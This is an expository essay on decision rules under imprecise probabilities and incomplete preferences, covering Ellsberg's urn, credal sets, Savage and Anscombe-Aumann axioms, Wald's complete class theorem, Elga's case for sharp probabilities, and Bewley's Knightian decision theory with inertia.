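# Decision rules for sets of beliefs and incomplete preferences

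## Choosing when several probability estimates are plausible

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what each choice will lead to. In the standard model, the agent has one probability for every way the world might be and picks the option with the best average result. Often, though, the evidence supports several probability estimates and gives no reason to prefer one, a case the standard model does not cover. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for this case: settle on one probability anyway, act only where all the plausible probabilities agree, choose something that is best according to at least one of them, guard against the worst of them, or limit regret. These rules give different answers even for very simple bets.

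### Expected utility and completeness

A state is a way the world may be. An option gives the agent an outcome in each state, and utility is the number that measures how good an outcome is. A belief, in the technical sense, is one probability distribution over the states. To find the expected utility of option f under belief p, multiply the utility of f in each state by the probability of that state and add up the results:

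E_p(f) = Σ p(s) × f(s)

Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* gives the example of a college graduate deciding whether to enter medical school. Suppose finishing has a utility of 10 for her, dropping out has a utility of 0, and the job she would otherwise take has a utility of 6 whatever happens. If her probability of finishing is 0.7, entering has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and she should enter. If it is 0.5, entering has an expected utility of only 5, and she should take the job. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability is 0.6.

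All this assumes that she has such a probability. Weirich thinks she may not, because she may know too little about her chances. On his view, even an ideal agent, who reflects instantly and without effort, can lack a precise probability, since reflection does not make up for missing information.

The most influential argument that an agent must have a single probability estimate is due to the statistician L. J. Savage. He derived both probabilities and the rule of maximising expected utility from axioms about preferences between options. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) point out in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that his first axiom is completeness, which says that for every pair of options, the agent prefers the first, prefers the second, or judges them equally good. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose own theory took the probabilities as given, likewise expected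 a person facing any two alternatives "to be able to tell which of the two he prefers".

The axiom is demanding because it covers every pair of options one could imagine, including those that nobody will ever offer. The graduate would have to be able to compare medical school with a job worth 5.9, one worth 6.0, one worth 6.1 and so on. Her preference would have to switch at some value, and that value divided by 10 would be her probability of finishing. If her preferences are complete over a rich enough set of options and satisfy the remaining axioms, she has a precise probability, whether or not she has ever thought of one.

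Cailloux and Destercke argue that real people violate the completeness axiom. One of their examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues on two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When 104 people chose directly between the two, 48% took the complete clean-up. Another 170 people named the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers implying that they preferred the complete clean-up. If people had a settled preference, the way of asking should not matter this much. A defender of completeness can still restrict the theory to one way of asking, and Cailloux and Destercke accept that this may be justified in some settings. Such results also do not settle whether a rational agent *ought* to have complete preferences.

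### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg further challenged the standard model with a thought experiment in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The chooser first picks between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
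| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A very frequent response, Ellsberg reported, is to prefer I to II and IV to III. Write r, b and y for the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let $100 have utility 1 and $0 utility 0. Then:

- preferring I to II means r > b;
- preferring IV to III means b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

No probabilities satisfy both lines. The standard model fails even for someone who dislikes taking chances, because there are only two prizes and the argument depends only on $100 being better than $0.

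The choices conflict with another of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some state, the size of that common payment should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, as do III and IV, and the second pair differs from the first only in the payment on yellow. So anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV. The urn is a counterexample to the idea that a reasonable person's firm preferences must come from a single probability. It is not a direct counterexample to completeness, because this chooser has no trouble ranking the bets.

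The dispute is over whether the choosers are reasonable. Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, but later laboratory work has often found the pattern, though at varying rates. Some of the people he asked, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him, broke them and still wanted to after thinking it over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports a deflationary explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people treat the odds as something the other party can manipulate. If the chooser suspects that whoever offers a bet on black has kept black balls out of the urn, and that whoever offers a bet on red or yellow has kept yellow balls out, then b is low in the first question and high in the second, and the contradiction disappears.

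Ellsberg explained these choices differently. People who made them told him, in effect, that they cared about the quality of their information as well as the prizes and likelihoods. He called this feature "ambiguity", and it depends on the amount, type, reliability and agreement of the information. The word now usually means uncertainty about which probabilities are right, as with black, as opposed to risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, as with red. Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high for things like the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

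### Sets of beliefs and where they come from

The chooser at the urn knows that exactly a third of the balls are red, so the plausible distributions give red a probability of 1/3, black some number λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − λ. A set of beliefs, or credal set, contains all the probability distributions that the agent treats as plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing the agent as a committee whose members each have one precise opinion.

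Each belief in the set gives an option an expected utility. The smallest of these values is the option's lower expectation and the largest is its upper expectation. (If there is no smallest or largest value, the limit takes its place.) If the prize is worth 1, a bet on red has a lower and an upper expectation of 1/3, while a bet on black has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 2/3. A bet on red or yellow is worth between 1/3 and 1, and a bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 under every belief. In both of Ellsberg's questions, the popular bet is the one with the same expected utility under every belief.

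Black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but those two ranges alone don't imply that the probabilities add up to exactly 2/3. Every belief in the set gives them that total, so the set keeps information that the ranges lose. This is a reason to work with the whole set and treat the two end points as a summary.

Sets of probabilities most often arise because there is little evidence. If one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed, a single probability of 0.5 for heads represents both cases in the same way. Sets distinguish them by giving heads a probability of 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second. However, the width of the range doesn't measure the amount of evidence, because conflicting evidence can also leave the range wide. If one witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable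 witness reports that it favours tails, the agent has more evidence than before but may still have a wide range.

When evidence is thin, a single belief that spreads probability evenly depends on how one describes the unknown quantity, as Jake Chandler has argued. In the encyclopedia's example, the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls. Suppose the time lies between 1 and 2 hours and the rate, in suitable units, is one divided by the time. Spreading probability evenly over the time gives a 2/3 chance that the time exceeds 80 minutes, while spreading it evenly over the rate gives a 1/2 chance. The set of all distributions over the possible times avoids this problem but contains next to no information.

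Several probability estimates can also be plausible because experts disagree. Averaging their opinions can produce a belief that none of them would accept. Suppose two experts agree that events X and Y are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The average gives each event a probability of 1/2, so independence would require both to happen with probability 1/4, but the average puts this at 5/18. X and Y are therefore correlated in the average, which both experts deny. A set containing only the two original opinions avoids this problem. However, the philosopher Isaac Levi wanted the set to include every weighted average of the beliefs in it, since each is a possible way to settle the conflict. This brings the correlation back, a difficulty noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*.

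Sets also arise where there is plenty of data of the wrong kind. Suppose one survey finds that 70% of households in a town own a car, and a separate survey finds that 60% own their home. What share own both? At least 30% must, because the two groups together come to 130% of the town, and at most 60% can. In general:

max{0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1} ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min{P(X), P(Y)}

This range would narrow only if a survey asked the same households both questions, not if the two surveys had larger samples. Statisticians call a model partly identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would leave a range of answers like this one.

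### Indifference and the inability to rank

If the graduate's evidence puts her chance of finishing medical school anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, medical school has a lower expectation of 5 and an upper expectation of 7. The job, at 6, falls in between. She may prefer neither, which could mean that she judges them equally good or that she has reached no judgement.

A small bonus distinguishes indifference from the lack of a preference. Suppose the employer adds a bonus worth 0.1, raising the job's value to 6.1. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the job, because it is better than the old job, which was exactly as good as medical school. If she still cannot say which she prefers, she was not indifferent before. The bonus doesn't settle the choice because her set of beliefs includes probabilities above 0.61, for which medical school is still better, and probabilities below it,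 for which the job is better. The bonus has to be small for the test to work, since one worth 1.5 would make the job better for every probability in her set.

Some economists and psychologists have dismissed the distinction, arguing that the agent must eventually choose something and that whatever it chooses can count as preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the small-bonus test as an answer to this, since the two attitudes lead to different behaviour. That seems right in principle, but an observer would need to see more than one choice to tell the difference, and would have to assume that the person's tastes did not change between choices. Tversky found that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often switch between them. The test is probably more useful to someone examining her own preferences than to someone observing her.

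An incomplete preference leaves some pairs of options unranked. Mark Kaplan argued that such preferences are sometimes obligatory, not just permissible, because a complete ranking would commit the agent to probabilities that its evidence does not support.

Incomplete preferences are closely connected to sets of beliefs. If the gaps in an incomplete ranking are filled in every way that respects the other axioms, each completed ranking yields a probability, and these probabilities form a set. But in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau shows that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms yields a set of expected-utility functions in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs. He needs a stronger version of another axiom to get back to pairs of one probability and one utility. Even then, the utilities can vary along with the probabilities, whereas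 much of the work on decision rules holds utility fixed.

### Early history

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty, and compared a man who knows the mix of balls in an urn with one who does not. But he thought that the second man, if he had to bet, would have to treat the chances as equal, which Ellsberg's respondents declined to do. John Maynard Keynes wrote in the same year that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size. The statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval of values, and many readers took him to mean that a precise number exists but is hidden from introspection. Levi later insisted that there may be no such number. Ellsberg's urn gives some reason to care about the difference, because someone with a hidden precise belief should still act on it, and no precise belief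 fits the choices people commonly make. C. A. B. Smith contributed to the line of statistical work that led to Peter Walley's 1991 book, which spread the name "imprecise probabilities". For preferences, Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a counterpart of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for agents who cannot compare every pair of options. Aumann found completeness doubtful even as a requirement of rationality. One of his theorems was false as stated, and his correction (Aumann 1964) added conditions under which it holds.

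### Four options

A small example shows how the rules differ. An event E has a probability p between 0.25 and 0.75, and the agent treats every value in that range as plausible. It can bet on E, bet against E, take a sure 0.4, or toss a fair coin to decide which of the two bets to make. The first three options come from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, and the coin toss is added here. All amounts are in units of utility, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

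| Option | Utility if E | Utility if not E | Expected utility at p | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on E | 1 | 0 | p | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bet against E | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Sure amount | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin mixture | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two bets have the same range of values, but one rises as the other falls, so the belief that makes one worth 0.75 makes the other worth 0.25. The bet on E is worth more than the sure amount when p is above 0.4, and the bet against E is worth more than the sure amount when p is below 0.6.

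For the mixture, the calculation is ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½, so p drops out. The agent still ends up with either 1 or 0, but the coin changes the chance of winning, which is now one half under every belief in the set. In a version of his experiment with two urns, Ellsberg did not let people choose both the urn and the colour freely. He remarked that if they could, they might toss a coin to pick the colour, and that this might change their choices.

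## The case for settling on a single probability

An agent that finds every probability of E between 0.25 and 0.75 plausible can pick one of them and act on it. If it picks 0.5, the two bets and the coin mixture are each worth 0.5, which is more than the sure 0.4. Defenders of this policy appeal to theorems that derive a single probability from plausible conditions on choice. They also point out that the agent has to choose something, and that a single probability always gives a ranking of the options.

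### What the preference axioms deliver

Besides completeness and the sure-thing principle, Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, assumed that:

- preferences are transitive, so an agent that prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h;
- the agent ranks outcomes in the same way whatever the state;
- which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize;
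- it is not indifferent between all outcomes;
- a strict preference survives any change of outcome in a sufficiently small part of the states.

If there are finitely many outcomes, a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when it orders options by expected utility under some probability. As *Savage's subjective expected utility model* explains, that probability is unique, and so is the utility apart from the choice of its zero and unit. The last axiom requires a very rich set of states, because it must be possible to divide every event with positive probability into less probable ones. *On rereading Savage* (2021) presents the approach as a justification for subjective priors in statistics, which are the probability distributions people hold before seeing the data.

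In 1963, a year after Aumann's paper on incomplete preferences, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a simpler derivation that took some probabilities as known. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) describe the setup as a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel. Everyone agrees on the wheel's chances, each agent judges the horses' chances for itself, and the payout on the wheel may depend on which horse wins.

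Two of the axioms are again completeness and transitivity. Independence requires an agent that prefers f to g to prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h. The Archimedean axiom rules out options so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of them decides the matter. From these four it follows that the agent ranks options by

U(h) = Σ_s Σ_x v_s(x) × h_s(x)

where h_s(x) is the known chance that option h yields outcome x in state s, and v_s(x) is the value the agent puts on that outcome in that state. This does not yet fix a probability for s. If money in rain counts for twice as much as money in sunshine, the agent may think rain twice as likely, or may just need money more when it rains. A fifth axiom, state-independence, requires it to rank lotteries in the same way in every state that matters to it. The formula then becomes

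U(h) = Σ_s μ(s) Σ_x v(x) × h_s(x)

with a unique probability μ, provided the agent is not indifferent between all options. There is still a catch. Someone could rank lotteries identically in rain and sunshine but care twice as much about all of them in rain, and μ would then overstate how likely she thinks rain is.

The axioms strongly constrain the agent's preferences in the four-option example. Suppose the agent sees no reason to favour either bet and is indifferent between them. By independence, the coin mixture is exactly as good as each bet. Since the mixture is worth 0.5 under every belief, each bet must be worth 0.5 too. The agent should therefore take either bet over the sure 0.4, and it cannot prefer the mixture to both bets as a hedge. This argument does not apply to an agent that cannot rank the two bets, but such an agent violates completeness.

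Completeness is one of the theorems' premises, so they have limited force against someone who rejects it. They also leave open which probability to settle on, since 0.3 satisfies the axioms as well as 0.7 does. Finally, acting as if one had a probability may differ from having one. *Day 2*, a set of summer-school notes on such theorems, uses the name "Reality Condition" for the extra premise that a person who can be represented as having probabilistic beliefs really has them. This last limitation probably matters least here, because an agent that always acts as if it had one probability has settled on one for practical purposes.

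### Wald's complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald reached single probabilities without assuming completeness. In his theory, a decision rule gives an action for every possible set of data. The risk R(θ, δ) is the expected loss from rule δ if the true state is θ, where loss is the negative of utility. One rule dominates another if its risk is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it.

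The theorem is simplest with finitely many states. Suppose that all risks are finite, that the agent may randomise between rules, and that the set of rules is compact (roughly, limits of available rules are also available, with risks no higher than the limiting ones). Then for every admissible rule δ* there is a prior π such that

Σ π(θ) × R(θ, δ*) ≤ Σ π(θ) × R(θ, δ) for every available rule δ.

δ* is thus a best response to π, or what statisticians call a Bayes rule. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) give a geometric proof in *Bayes with No Shame*. With two states, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its two risks. Randomising between two rules gives the points on the line between them, so the points form a convex region. Admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. At any point on that edge, some straight line touches the region without cutting into it. The line's slope gives the relative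 weights of the two states. Neither weight is negative, so dividing each by their total gives a prior.

In the four-option example, the coin mixture dominates the sure amount, because the mixture is worth 0.5 in both states and the sure amount is worth 0.4. The other three options are admissible. The bet on E is best if p is at least 0.5, the bet against E is best if p is at most 0.5, and the mixture ties with both when p is exactly 0.5. At any p, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so the sure amount is never the best choice. Without the coin, though, nothing would dominate it, which is why the theorem needs randomisation.

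Conversely, every best response to a prior is admissible if the prior gives every state a positive probability. But if the prior gives some state zero probability, a best response may do needlessly badly in that state.

The match between admissible rules and Bayes rules is looser with infinitely many states. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes that, without compactness or continuity, some admissible rules are not best responses to any prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives a common example, estimating the mean of a normal distribution under squared error. The sample mean is admissible, but it is a limit of Bayes rules rather than a Bayes rule itself. With a single observation x of variance 1 and a normal prior of mean 0 and variance K, the best estimate is x × K/(K + 1), which approaches x as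 K grows. Some limits of Bayes rules are not admissible, as Charles Stein showed for estimating several means at once. Duanmu and Roy recover a general match by allowing priors that use infinitesimal quantities.

Even where the theorem holds exactly, it covers only one fixed problem. Suppose an agent chooses between the bet on E and a sure 0.4 on Monday, and between the bet against E and a sure 0.4 on Tuesday. If it takes the sure amount both times, each choice is admissible in its own problem. But Monday's choice is best only if the probability p of E is at most 0.4, and Tuesday's only if p is at least 0.6, so no single probability makes both choices best.

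The same can happen within statistics. Polson and Zantedeschi point out that a rule may be admissible at every sample size and yet match a different prior at each. A textbook example is the estimate of a coin's bias that minimizes the largest expected squared error. After S heads in n tosses, the estimate is (S + √n/2)/(n + √n), which is the fraction of heads after adding √n imaginary tosses, half of them heads. The rule adds 2 imaginary tosses to a sample of 4 and 10 to a sample of 100, so the agent's initial opinion of the coin would depend on how many tosses it planned to make.

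A defender of single probabilities can reply by treating Monday and Tuesday as one problem. The two sure amounts total 0.8 and the two bets total 1 whatever happens, so the plan of taking both sure amounts is inadmissible. In principle, the same treatment could cover a lifetime of choices, and the theorem would then supply one prior for the entire plan. I find no flaw in the mathematics, but this approach requires the agent to judge complete plans in advance, and it still does not tie the prior to the agent's evidence.

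### Averaging the beliefs or taking the midpoint

An agent that wants a single probability still has to get one from its set. One method is to put a second-order probability on the set, meaning a weight for each belief according to how credible it is, and to average:

p̄(E) = Σ w_i × p_i(E)

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so averaging an option's expected utilities gives the same result as calculating its expected utility once under p̄. The argument for the method is that the agent should handle uncertainty about a probability like any other uncertainty.

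If the agent spreads its weight evenly over the range from 0.25 to 0.75, the average is 0.5, and either bet beats the sure 0.4. Uneven weights change the picture. With three quarters of the weight on 0.75 and the rest on 0.25, the average is 0.625, so the bet on E is best and the bet against E, at 0.375, falls below the sure amount. At Ellsberg's urn, an agent that treats black and yellow symmetrically arrives at 1/3 for each colour. It is then indifferent between bets I and II and between III and IV, so averaging does not reproduce the popular choices. (Rules with smooth ambiguity aversion keep the weights but penalise options whose value varies across the beliefs.)

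The difficulty is choosing the weights. Evidence too weak to support one probability for E may also be too weak to support exact weights, and adding a third layer of probabilities over the weights only postpones the problem. The regress stops naturally when the beliefs in the set are hypotheses about objective chances, such as the contents of an urn, and the weights are the agent's opinions about those hypotheses. It is harder to stop when the set comes from conflicting experts or the lack of any model.

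The midpoint rule avoids weights by using the middle of each event's probability range. In the four-option example this is again 0.5. But midpoints need not add up to 1. If an urn holds red, black and yellow balls in completely unknown proportions, each colour has a range from 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 0.5. Someone who valued bets this way would pay up to 0.5 for a ticket on each colour, or 1.5 for three tickets that together always pay 1. Averaging all the distributions in the set avoids this, because the result is itself a probability distribution.

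### Exact prices from vague evidence

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. The evidence about whether the next object will be toothpaste seems too odd for an exact probability, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more fitting. Under the midpoint rule, a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste is worth exactly $45, so the agent should pay at most $45 for it. Elga finds this just as suspicious as a probability of exactly 45%, because it would be strange for evidence that cannot determine an exact probability to determine an exact price.

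Elga argues against the person who keeps a set of beliefs but bets according to its midpoint. He concludes that perfectly rational agents have single probabilities, in part because looser rules let an agent turn down a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit. His thesis allows for several permissible probabilities on the same evidence, as long as the agent has just one of them, though he grants that this combination may have its own difficulties. One person could then settle on 45% for the toothpaste and another on 30%. This weakens the charge of false precision, but it makes the choice of number partly arbitrary.

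A common reply is that the agent must act anyway. If the ticket is on sale for $30, she will either buy it or not. But buying it is consistent with every probability from 30% upwards, so one purchase does not commit her to a single price. She could buy at anything up to $10, sell at anything above $80, and decide case by case in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports James Joyce's objection that behaviour alone cannot show when a choice reveals what someone wants. The need to act leads to exact odds only if her choices at different prices must be consistent with each other, and defending that requirement means relying again on the axioms or on avoidable losses.

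Defenders can also report the vagueness separately with a sensitivity analysis. The analyst finds the best option under one probability, repeats the calculation for others in the range, and reports where the answer changes. For the graduate considering medical school, the two options tie at the midpoint of her range, so the employer's small bonus makes the job better. A sensitivity analysis would show that medical school is still better over nearly half of the range. In the four-option example, it gives the agent a reason to break the tie at 0.5 in favour of the coin mixture, because the mixture beats the sure amount at every plausible probability and each bet beats it at only some.

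This makes the policy more transparent, but the agent still acts on the number it started with, even when the best option changes within the range. The range the analyst explores is also effectively a set of beliefs. The remaining disagreement is over whether that set should affect the choice or only the accompanying report.

### Weight of evidence as resistance to change

Sets of beliefs seemed to have an advantage with the two coins, one tossed a hundred times and one never tossed, because a single probability of 0.5 for heads describes both and doesn't show the difference in evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (how far it favours one hypothesis over another). Defenders of single probabilities answer that the probability of heads reflects the balance, while the weight is reflected in how little new evidence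 would change that probability. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this stability resiliency.

Suppose the agent begins by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After S heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss is (S + 1)/(n + 2). If the first coin has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses and the second has never been tossed, both get a probability of 0.5. Three heads in a row would raise the first coin's probability to 54/105, or about 0.51, and the second coin's to 4/5. Even before any new toss, the agent gives two heads in a row a probability of about 0.25 with the first coin and 1/3 with the second. A single probability distribution therefore contains much more information than its probability for the next toss.

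The difference also affects what the agent should do. Suppose it may watch one trial toss before betting on either side. Its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.67 with the untested coin, but only to about 0.505 with the familiar one, so it should pay much more to see the untested coin tossed.

This is a good answer to the complaint that a single probability cannot represent the amount of evidence, but the agent must still choose a precise starting point. An agent that started with the equivalent of 20 imaginary tosses, half of them heads, would also give the untested coin 0.5, but three heads would raise this only to 13/23, or about 0.57. The lack of evidence about the coin does not determine which of these starting points the agent should use.

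A probability can also be stable without a large body of evidence. Elga mentions the question of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about this, yet a probability near 50% is clearly right, and almost nothing short of a complete count would change it.

Finally, a probability's resistance to change makes no difference to a single bet if the agent can't learn anything first. An agent with a probability of 0.5 for each coin values a one-off bet on either at 0.5, whereas many of Ellsberg's respondents would prefer the familiar coin. A defender of single probabilities can accept valuing the bets equally, arguing that only the prize and the chance of winning it should matter in a one-off bet.

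## Acting only when every belief agrees, and otherwise keeping the status quo

An agent can also keep its whole set of beliefs and act on a comparison only when every belief in the set supports it. The economist Truman Bewley built a theory of choice on this idea in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a 1986 discussion paper later published in a journal (Bewley, 2002). In this theory, when the beliefs disagree, the agent carries on with what it was already going to do.

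Bewley came to the theory after failing to explain rigid wages with the usual tools of economics. He was also puzzled that people disagree about decisions all the time but seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. Suppose two managers have the same aims, constraints and information but make different decisions. If both maximise expected utility and the problem has a single best answer for each probability, their probabilities must differ, so they should be willing to bet against each other. They might not bet because each suspects the other of knowing more, but Bewley found this hard to reconcile with how fond people are of their own decisions.

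### The axioms without completeness

Bewley starts from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and drops completeness. In the simplest version all payoffs are already in units of utility, so an option is a list of numbers, one for each state. He makes six assumptions about strict preference:

- It is transitive, and the agent never prefers an option to itself.
- The agent prefers an option that pays more in some state and no less in any other.
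- If the agent prefers y to x, it also prefers every option close enough to y.
- Independence holds: mixing both options with the same third one never creates or removes a preference.
- Once the agent knows that an event has happened, only the payoffs within that event matter.
- If everyone agrees on the probability of an event, the agent values a bet on it accordingly.

From these he derives a closed convex set Π of beliefs such that

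x is preferred to y if and only if E_p(x) > E_p(y) for every p in Π.

Economists call a preference that follows this unanimity rule a Bewley preference. Every belief in the set Π gives each state a positive probability and matches the probabilities that everyone accepts. If the preference is complete, Π contains a single belief and the agent maximises expected utility.

The proof shows where the extra beliefs come from. By independence, the agent prefers x to y exactly when it prefers the difference x − y to nothing, so the gambles it prefers to nothing determine all its preferences. If it likes a gamble, it also likes any positive multiple of it, and if it likes two gambles, it likes their sum, so these gambles form a cone with its tip at zero. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the cone is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the tilt of the boundary gives the probabilities.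 Without completeness, there can be gambles that the agent wants neither to take nor to offer to somebody else. The cone is then narrower, and it takes many flat boundaries to mark it out, each with its own tilt and therefore a different belief.

The set is convex because a gamble with a positive expected value under two beliefs also has one under any weighted average of them. Adding these averages to the set therefore never changes the preferences of an agent that follows the unanimity rule. This removes some of the worry about the two experts who agree that X and Y are independent but whose averaged beliefs make the events correlated.

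The rule compares the expected utilities of two options under each belief, rather than comparing their overall ranges. If the probability of E is between 0.25 and 0.75, an ordinary bet on E that pays 1 has an expected utility between 0.25 and 0.75, and a bet that pays 1.1 has one between 0.275 and 0.825. These ranges overlap, but the agent still prefers the bet that pays 1.1 because it is better under every belief.

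A second theorem covers options that yield lotteries over ordinary outcomes. Bewley assumes that the agent can rank all lotteries once it knows the state, and that it ranks them the same way in every state. The agent then has one utility function, so all the gaps in its preferences come from its beliefs. Nau's more general result drops this assumption and lets utilities vary as well as beliefs.

Bewley doesn't claim that people obey all these axioms. He defends the ones about known probabilities as sensible for lotteries that people play many times, because average results then come close to expected values. His economic applications need only one direction of the theorem: if someone prefers x to y, then x has the higher expected utility under every belief in some set.

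### Undominated plans and inertia

Incomplete preferences often don't determine which option to choose. Bewley's first assumption about behaviour, maximality, is that the agent follows a plan that no other available plan beats under every belief. For a single choice, an option is permissible unless there is one alternative that has higher expected utility under every belief.

When the agent can choose among the bet on E, the bet against E, the sure 0.4 and the coin mixture, maximality excludes only the sure amount, which the mixture dominates. If the agent has neither the mixture nor any other way to randomise, the sure amount becomes permissible, because neither bet beats it under every belief. Maximality can therefore permit an option that is not best under any belief. E-admissibility, a stricter rule, forbids such options.

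The second assumption is inertia. When a new option turns up, the agent takes it only if it prefers the new option to what it would otherwise have done. Suppose the agent already holds the sure 0.4 and someone unexpectedly offers to swap it for the bet on E. The swap gains 0.6 if E happens and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. At the lowest probability of E, the expected change is

0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.15,

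so the agent keeps the sure amount. It also turns down the bet against E, which looks equally bad when the probability of E is 0.75. But it gives up the sure amount for the coin mixture.

Bewley allows randomised plans, so an agent offered both bets at once can make the mixture by flipping a coin. The coin doesn't have to be fair, because any device that picks the bet on E with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7 gives an expected utility above 0.4 under every belief. The theory does not determine which of these devices the agent will use.

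Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. For him, rational people use their reason and knowledge to serve their own interests and values as well as they can. If the beliefs disagree about two plans, this standard doesn't favour either, so switching would be just as rational as staying. Inertia also stops the agent from trading in a circle among options it cannot rank and losing a little money each time.

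An economist who thinks that all choices reveal preferences will find this odd, because someone who stays with the sure 0.4 seems to have shown that he prefers it. Bewley answers that preferences explain only some behaviour. A person may choose erratically between options he cannot rank, and this is irrational only if one insists that his choices must serve a fixed goal.

### Surprises and neglected possibilities

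In Bewley's strictest version of inertia, a person begins with a tree of all the situations she thinks may arise and a plan for what to do in each. A surprise is a situation outside the tree, to which she had given probability zero, and it brings new decisions. If she can still carry out her original plan, she abandons it only for one that is better under every belief in the new problem. The status quo is therefore her original plan, which may involve a lot of activity.

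Bewley argues that giving probability zero to something that then happens is irrational only if there was good reason to think it might happen. Few offers are complete surprises, however, and he gives an example in which it is a mistake to treat a merely unlikely offer as if it had probability zero.

A person spends money now and in a later period, and spending x in either period has utility log(1 + x). Her later income will be 3 in a bad state and 5 in a good one, and the probability of the bad state lies between 1/6 and 1/3. She can borrow now without interest. Between the two periods, she has a small chance α of being offered insurance that pays her two units in the bad state for every unit she gives up in the good state.

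Suppose she ignores the insurance and borrows 2, which leaves her 1 in the bad state and 3 in the good one. This plan is best if the bad state has probability 1/3, so no other plan without insurance beats it under every belief. If she is then offered the insurance, she doesn't buy it, because at a probability of 1/6 each small unit of cover would lower her expected utility by about 1/48, even though at 1/3 it would raise it by about 1/12.

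Now suppose she had thought of the insurance at the start and considered borrowing a little more, planning to buy the same amount of cover if she got the chance. Bewley's formulas give the following gains for each small unit of extra borrowing:

| | Bad state has probability 1/6 | Bad state has probability 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance is offered | 1/48 | 1/12 |
| Insurance is not offered | 1/24 | 0 |

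For probabilities in between, the gains lie between these values. If there is any chance of insurance, the new plan is better under every belief, so the original plan fails even the test of maximality. The size of α doesn't matter, because the original plan was the best response to the belief at the edge of her range. Under that belief, a little extra borrowing does almost no harm, so even a very small chance of a gain justifies it. If she had started from a plan that was best for some probability below 1/3, she could rationally have planned not to buy the insurance, as long as α was small enough. But Bewley can't just restrict people to such plans, because sometimes the only undominated improvement on the status quo is a best response to a belief near the edge.

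Bewley therefore offers two other versions of inertia. In the first, the person expects new options but uses them only if they make her better off than ignoring them would. He proves that some undominated plan has this property if the new options are independent of everything else that matters to her. The insurance in the example isn't independent, since it pays out exactly when her income is low. In the second, looser version, people make approximate plans and drop them only when they see an improvement. They do this because nobody can plan a whole life in advance, which Bewley attributes to a lack of imagination that faster computers would not cure. He recommends this version for applications, but admits that it makes the idea of rational behaviour ambiguous.

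### Prices, bets and missing insurance

The theory predicts a gap between buying and selling prices. If utility is proportional to money over small stakes, an agent whose probability for E ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 will buy a ticket that pays $1 if E occurs only when the price is below $0.25, and will sell one only when the price is above $0.75. At prices in between, it does neither. An agent with a single probability of 0.5 would want to trade at any price except $0.50.

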